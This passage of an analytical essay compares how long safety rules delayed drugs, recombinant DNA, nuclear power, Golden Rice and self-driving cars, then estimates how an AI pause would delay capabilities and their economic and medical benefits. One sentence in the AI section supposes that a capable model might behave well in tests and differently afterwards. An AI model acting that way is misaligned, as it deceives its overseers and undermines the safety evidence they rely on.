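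The moratorium lasted about seven months, and some experiments waited up to two years for the guidelines. These figures don't measure the effect on the field, but that effect cannot have been much larger. Scientists working with Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982, only eight years after the pause began. The guidelines did hinder some competitors. A Harvard team had to take its insulin experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England, while the Genentech group used synthetic DNA, which faced looser restrictions.

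Grace notes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year worldwide, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban followed an experiment in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. It is perhaps the clearest example of a safety rule stopping a line of research for decades. Yet 20 years after the ban ended, no strep A vaccine had reached the market, so the science is evidently difficult. The ban may therefore have delayed a vaccine by much less than its full length, or possibly by more if researchers who would have solved the problem left the field.

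### Nuclear power after the 1970s

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Its actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no company started building an American power reactor that it later finished.

Safety rules are an obvious possible cause of the slowdown in American nuclear construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in 1975, added requirements that often applied to plants already under construction. It added more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Construction costs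 rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the US, and fell in some countries and periods, and it concludes that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the same researchers, emphasises the Three Mile Island accident, which happened when about a third of the American fleet was under construction. The cost of those plants soared.

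Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering's team of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object that the study uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Leaving out interest hides much of what slow construction cost the utilities. At 8 percent interest, if spending is spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 23 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 93 percent to one that takes 15.

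The collapse in reactor building had other causes besides regulation, even if regulation explains most of the rise in costs. American electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they placed no new orders in the months before Three Mile Island. High interest rates made expensive projects cost even more, and utilities could burn coal or, later, natural gas instead.

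The 35-year gap in American construction is therefore an upper limit on the delay that safety rules caused, and nobody can say with much confidence how much shorter the true delay was. The delay was also national, since France, South Korea, China and others kept building reactors. The American slump may have slowed invention everywhere, since most reactors now under construction are of types developed before 1970, but it didn't stop other countries from generating nuclear electricity.

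Relaxing rules may not reverse such a decline quickly. A Georgia utility began building two reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2013. They opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because few American companies still knew how to build reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. That shortens the wait for a licence, but a utility still has to build the plant at a price its customers will pay.

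### Golden Rice and self-driving cars

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version in 2000, hoping to prevent blindness and death among children in poor countries. The Philippines approved it as food in December 2019 and for commercial growing in July 2021, more than 21 years after the first version. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the growing permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety.

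Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade by not introducing Golden Rice. They assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s. But the 2000 version contained too little beta-carotene to help most people, and Syngenta, an agricultural company, did not report a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders later had to abandon a promising line because it grew badly in the field. At least five of the 21 years, and probably several more, were therefore spent on ordinary development. Regulators in the US, Canada and Australia cleared the rice as food in 2017 and 2018, but few people there lack vitamin A, so these approvals did little for the people it is meant to help.

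In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how road deaths would differ if the US allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They simulated many combinations of assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Earlier introduction saved more lives over the long term in every combination, and in some cases more than half a million, partly because experience with cars on the road makes later cars safer.

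Furman makes a similar argument about regulation in general in *Regulating AI*. He thinks regulators should compare autonomous cars with human drivers rather than with perfection, and should count the crashes that slower development fails to prevent. He cites a 2024 study, covering 7.1 million miles, that found Waymo's driverless cars had a much lower crash rate than human drivers. Waymo employees wrote the study, but it suggests that waiting for a near-perfect car would have led to more deaths wherever Waymo was able to operate.

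Arizona and California let companies carry passengers in driverless cars before the technology was near-perfect. The cars spread slowly mainly because they were expensive and difficult to make reliable. An accident did end one company's service. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and expanded to other cities.

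### Why some delays last months and others decades

| Case | Length | Temporary by design? | Did other countries go ahead? | Part played by cost or demand | Did evidence of safety end the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drug approval | About two years for a typical drug, ten or more for a few | No | Yes, especially Britain | Trials made each drug more expensive | Yes, drug by drug |
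| American nuclear power | At most 35 years for new building | No | Yes | Large | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, or up to two years for some work | Yes | Mostly they paused too | Small | Yes, gradually |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Up to 21 years before approval, then a court ban | No | Only where few people needed it | Technical problems, and little profit for a seller | No |
| Self-driving cars | No clear national delay from safety rules | Permits can be suspended | Yes | Large | Partly, through permits |

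A long gap between an invention and its use is weak evidence against a safety rule. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. No regulator caused that delay of more than ten years.

The delays were short when the people involved could do something definite to end them. The biologists who paused in 1974 listed particular experiments, met within months and wanted to get back to work. A drug company in 1970 faced an expensive trial, but it knew roughly what the trial had to show. The requirements for nuclear plants, however, could change after builders had poured the concrete. Golden Rice passed its safety reviews, but opponents could reopen the question in court, and they won.

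Money helps to explain which delays persisted. A successful drug can earn enough to pay for years of trials, so companies kept applying for approval. Golden Rice had charitable backing, but no company expected large profits from poor farmers. Nuclear power had wealthy supporters but cheaper rivals, and each added year of construction made it less competitive. When a technology has such rivals, a rule can delay it just by raising its price enough that buyers choose something else. Once engineers and suppliers leave the industry, the delay can continue even after the rule is removed.

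### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Rivalry is the main reason to expect shorter delays for AI. A government that fears losing military power to a competitor has a much stronger reason to lift a restriction than one whose patients wait longer for heart drugs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly continued a large programme. Furman thinks European rules have already slowed AI in Europe, although the study he cites is about how a privacy law affected investment in new companies. If he is right, the leading companies in the US and China carried on.

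However, competition between countries does not always override caution. The US tolerated lagging behind Britain in new medicines for well over a decade, and it let other countries overtake it in building reactors. Grace adds that many countries have held back from cloning people or altering their children's genes without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks doing so could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But cloning and gene editing would take a generation to benefit a country, whereas a government might expect an advantage from better AI within months.

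AI also changes much faster than medicine, so a rule that seems moderate in medicine could be severe in AI. A drug can stay useful for decades, even after a two-year wait for approval. Most AI models would be obsolete after the same wait, and companies would fight such a rule harder than drug makers fought theirs.

Software is easy to copy. A country that wants nuclear power has to spend years building plants, but anyone with suitable computers can run a model once they have its weights. Easy copying should shorten the benefit delay after a restriction ends. It also makes it hard for one country to keep its people from using models released elsewhere. It shortens the capability delay much less, because somebody still has to train the model.

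AI training may be easier to restrict than most of these technologies because it depends on the narrow chip supply chain that Carlsmith describes. Biologists, by contrast, could do recombinant DNA experiments in ordinary laboratories all over the world. A halt in making training chips that lasted many years might also leave too few people who know how to restart production, as the long gap in orders did in American reactor building.

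Public fear could also cause a long delay. Thalidomide led to a law within about a year, and the requirement it created is still in force more than 60 years later. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some work for weeks, but an AI accident that killed many people would be much more like thalidomide.

A long pause on AI could be hard to end. Biologists relaxed their guidelines on recombinant DNA after years of experiments without a disaster. Years of safe experience with today's AI models would be weaker evidence about a far more capable model, particularly if it could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Unless researchers find a test that most experts trust, requirements for AI could keep growing, as they did for nuclear power, rather than being relaxed as they were after the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments.

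Applying the historical figures to AI gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose a rule multiplied the cost of AI progress by 1.8 to 2.3, as Grabowski and colleagues estimate for drugs, and companies did not spend more to compensate. Progress would run at 43 to 56 percent of its normal pace. Starting in 2027, that would delay a 2030 arrival of transformative AI by about two and a half to four years, and a 2050 arrival by 18 to 30 years. Peltzman's larger estimate, with 16 new drugs a year instead of 41, would give delays of about five and 36 years respectively.

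These figures are probably too high for a rule that only one country adopts, since its rivals would continue developing AI. They are also high because AI companies have so far increased their spending very quickly, as drug companies did after 1962. A worldwide stop as long as the gap in American reactor building would delay transformative AI by 35 years, from 2030 to 2065 or from 2050 to 2085. But during that gap, other countries kept building reactors, and American utilities could burn coal and gas instead. A worldwide AI stop of that length would require every country able to train the most advanced models to refrain for 35 years, while companies and governments still wanted what the models could do.

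## How long benefits take to follow new capabilities

Delaying an AI capability delays its benefits by the same amount only if people have everything else they need to use it. Most benefits also depend on something besides AI, such as a clinical trial, a factory or trained staff. Surveys from 2026 suggest that people cannot use much of what existing models could do because they lack these inputs. A short pause would therefore do little to delay the benefits of many everyday uses, but it could postpone some new medicines by its full length.

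### When people are waiting for something else

Suppose an AI system for hospitals would be ready in 2030, but patients can't benefit from it until hospitals finish modernising their records in 2033. A safety policy that delayed the system by two years, to 2032, would not delay the benefits to patients. A ten-year delay, to 2040, would delay them by seven years.

If the other input will be ready *G* years after the AI was originally due, delaying the AI by *D* years delays the benefit by *D* − *G* years, or not at all if *G* is larger than *D*. If the other input will be ready before the AI was originally due, the benefit is delayed by the full *D* years. The table shows the benefit delay for a capability due in 2030.

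| When the other input is ready | Two-year capability delay | Five-year capability delay | Ten-year capability delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2033 | None | 2 years | 7 years |
| 2040 | None | None | None |

Delaying an AI capability can leave its benefit on schedule only if people can start the other necessary work without the AI. A hospital can modernise its records while it waits, but nobody can test a drug before someone has designed it. If an AI would design a drug in 2030 and the trials would take ten years, a two-year capability delay moves the drug from 2040 to 2042. A long wait between a capability and its benefit therefore doesn't by itself make a capability delay harmless.

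How much a delay postpones benefits also depends on when transformative AI would otherwise arrive. If that is 2030, many institutions will probably be unprepared to use it, so a short delay might postpone benefits only slightly. By 2050, hospitals and factories will have had 20 more years to adapt to earlier AI, so the same delay would postpone benefits by more.

### How many businesses use AI, and how much they gain

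The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent.

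Census figures on AI use from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The same note reports that more than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. Actual use through early May was slightly lower, between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

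The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because large firms adopt AI more often. In October, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI across recent surveys, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by number of employees.

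Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Its data apparently come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not be typical. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

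AI use has so far had little measurable effect on most firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

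AI that only writes code doesn't shorten the time programmers spend designing, testing and reviewing each program. Those steps can cause delays even in software, where one might expect benefits to come fastest because programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their work instantly.

Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes it three times as fast, while the other steps take as long as before. Releases would then rise by about 29 percent. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 50 percent. If other work holds back releases this much, software users would lose very little from a one-year delay to a better coding model. They would lose more if the better model could also do the testing and review.

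### The case for decades of diffusion

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects will stay gradual even if its capabilities improve quickly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a capability to its effects into four stages: developers build a better model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

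They argue that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. Earlier technology has already made many of those parts efficient, while regulation or coordination problems hold back the rest. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In law and scientific research, AI may make everyone more productive without benefiting society much, because competitors use it to outdo each other.

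Some of their evidence comes from how people used earlier models. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then greatly increased the use of such reasoning by automatically selecting when to apply it, which quickly removed a barrier that had looked like slow human habit.

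The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* also questions the comparison with older technologies, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without following the same course as electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would overcome the outside obstacles, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. The 2026 surveys can't settle this dispute because they measure what firms do with models that still need a lot of human help.

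Even if diffusion takes decades, a two-year pause could delay the benefits only slightly or by the full two years. If firms spend the pause reorganising around existing models, they may adopt the next ones faster and make up most of the lost time. But if each new capability requires its own decades of adaptation, which start only when it arrives, the benefits come two years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of past delays is consistent with both possibilities. The first seems more likely for office software, where the same training and data systems can serve many generations of models, and the second for new kinds of machinery.

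### Growth with frozen or slower AI

Kokotajlo is much more optimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about what existing models can do. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI progress stopped today, the next 20 years would still bring a change comparable to the internet, as companies built new software and businesses around the models they already had. A columnist at Semafor agrees that current capabilities could support years of growth if companies build more data centres.

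The internet's effect on productivity gives a rough idea of what this would mean. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and economists credit computers and the internet with much of the increase. An extra 1.4 percentage points a year for nine years raises output per hour by about 13 percent. That is a large gain but far short of an industrial revolution, so even if Kokotajlo is right, frozen AI would not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect about a third as much extra growth a year over the next three years, which fits a slow start but doesn't confirm the 20-year forecast.

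Kokotajlo expects far more from Plan A, which slows AI down but allows it to match top human experts in the 2030s. He treats such AIs as extra workers whose number can double once or twice a year, limited by how fast factories can make chips and robots. They would have little effect on total output while they were a small share of the workforce. Once they outnumbered people, the economy would grow almost as fast as their number did.

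In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to about one doubling a year, fearing that anything faster would be destabilising. They cap compute and robots and let companies trade permits for them. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that puts total growth during the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, which works out at 70 percent a year on average.

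Astral Codex Ten reports that these payments rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, whereas output that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. The payments depend on the amount of compute produced rather than on total output. This may explain the difference, and it makes the payments a poor guide to how much living standards would improve.

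Most economists expect nothing like this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI could match highly competent chief executives and robots could run factories on their own. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in that case, compared with 2.5 percent overall. At 3.5 percent, output grows by 41 percent in a decade. The forecasts listed in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) include one from Goldman Sachs that adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that adds 2.8.

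Some forecasts are higher. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has output 32 percent higher by 2030. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years with claims that world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year.

Economic theory supports Kokotajlo's basic mechanism. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines replace human labour, and growth generally rises in them. The dispute is mostly about whether AI could replace people in nearly every task, and how fast factories could build the robots. At its fastest sustained pace, China's economy took about seven years to double. Doubling every year would require mines, power plants and construction to keep up, and a shortage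 of any of them would slow the rest. Kokotajlo's forecast seems much too fast for the early 2030s, although the economists' 3.5 percent looks low for a world in which robots do all factory work.

The disagreement about growth also affects estimates of how much output a year of delay would lose. If AI raises annual growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, a one-year delay leaves output about 1 percent lower at each later date for as long as the faster growth lasts. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that an economy with autonomous AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points faster on average than one in which AI remains a tool. A one-year delay to such agents would leave output about 4 percent lower. If output would otherwise double every year, the same delay would leave it about half as large. If Plan A's growth figures are right, each year of delay would therefore lose a great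 deal of output, and Kokotajlo argues for accepting that loss because of the danger of going faster.

### Medicine and the limits on faster research

Amodei (2024) predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that once AI can carry out research, it could speed up medicine by compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies.

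He starts from the claim that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them. He accepts that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, that many experiments must be done in sequence, and that the law requires clinical trials. He argues that these limits would matter most at first and that AI would gradually find ways around some of them, for example by replacing animal experiments with laboratory tests.

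Clinical trials are the hardest part of this forecast to defend. According to BIO, an American industry group, drugs approved in 2011–2020 took an average of 10.5 years to go from the start of human trials to approval, and regulatory review accounted for only 1.3 of those years. About 92 percent of the drugs that entered human trials were never approved. At that average pace, a drug that powerful AI designed on its first day would reach patients just after Amodei's ten years ended. Alexander's hope that Plan A could bring cancer cures by 2035 also requires much faster trials, since a typical drug approved in 2035 would have entered trials in about 2024.

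More effective drugs could shorten trials, because a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to demonstrate it. In 2020, companies went from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to an authorised vaccine in less than a year. But governments paid them to run several stages at once, and the disease was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections. Trials of a treatment for ageing or Alzheimer's disease would take longer, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients decline more slowly. Amodei's timescale is therefore more plausible for discoveries, and for treatments with fast and obvious effects, than for treatments of diseases that progress slowly.

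Existing AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on it. The company says it went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug works, and larger trials will take years.

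In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the early record of drugs that companies had discovered with AI. In the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the drugs succeeded, a better rate than the industry average. In the second stage, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the industry average. The second figure comes from only about ten drugs, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules than at working out what would cure a disease.

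More recent results are mixed. Recursion, which also uses AI to find drugs, dropped a treatment for a brain disorder in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers relied heavily on computer simulation. No drug designed mainly by AI had won approval by the end of 2025.

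Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and 10.5 years to test and approve it. If AI finds the drug ten times as fast, the total falls from 15.5 years to 11, a saving of less than a third. AI could do more good by choosing better drugs to test. If 16 percent of drugs passed their trials instead of 8 percent, the same spending on trials would produce twice as many medicines. Doubling the pass rate would probably require better models than those used to design the drugs now in trials, so a pause could deprive patients of useful medicines even though AI saves only a few years on each one.

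### Which benefits a pause would postpone

A pause in training new models would leave the benefits of existing ones largely intact. Doctors could keep using AI to write up notes or check a diagnosis, and firms could keep learning how to use the models they have. AI companies might serve more customers with the compute they no longer needed for training. But that depends on the policy. In Gan's simulations, customers lose services when a lab puts all its compute into safety research.

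If safety policy delayed better models, the benefits that need them would also come later, but how much later would depend on what else they need. In Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts, which claim to answer 377 open questions, with his bank's failure to build a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Mathematicians need little besides the AI and time to check its proofs, so a two-year pause would delay further results by about two years. The bank isn't yet making good use of the models it can already buy, so its customers might not notice the pause.

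Benefits that need superintelligence would face the longest delay under a plan that stops AI at expert level. Nobody knows whether expert-level AI could find a cure for ageing or whether that would take superintelligence, and the answer could affect the number of lives lost more than the exact length of the plan.

The table applies the two-input rule to medicine, assuming that better models would arrive in 2030 and that the policy doesn't change how long trials take.

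| Medical benefit | AI it needs | What else it needs | Two-year capability delay | Ten-year capability delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic notes and second opinions | Existing models | Staff training and liability rules | None | None |
| An AI-designed drug already in trials | Existing models | The remaining trials | None | None |
| A hospital system that needs modern records | Better models | Records that will be ready in 2033 | None | 7 years |
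| A drug that AI would design in 2030 | Better models | About ten years of trials after design | 2 years | 10 years |
| A cure for ageing | Superintelligence, or perhaps expert-level AI | Long trials | Up to 2 years | Up to 10 years |

The delay for a new drug could be shorter than the table shows if companies already have more promising candidates than they can afford to test. Extra candidates found by better AI would then have to wait for testing, so patients would lose only the improvement in candidate quality. The delay could be longer if better AI would also have sped up the trials.

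Policies that restrict data centres are more likely to delay the benefits of existing models. Rajan, who favours slowing data centre construction to gain time for regulation and retraining, points out that this would make AI more expensive to use. He expects investors to move scarce compute away from developing new models, which would reduce the effect on customers. But a hospital relying on falling prices to afford an existing model might still have to wait longer for it.
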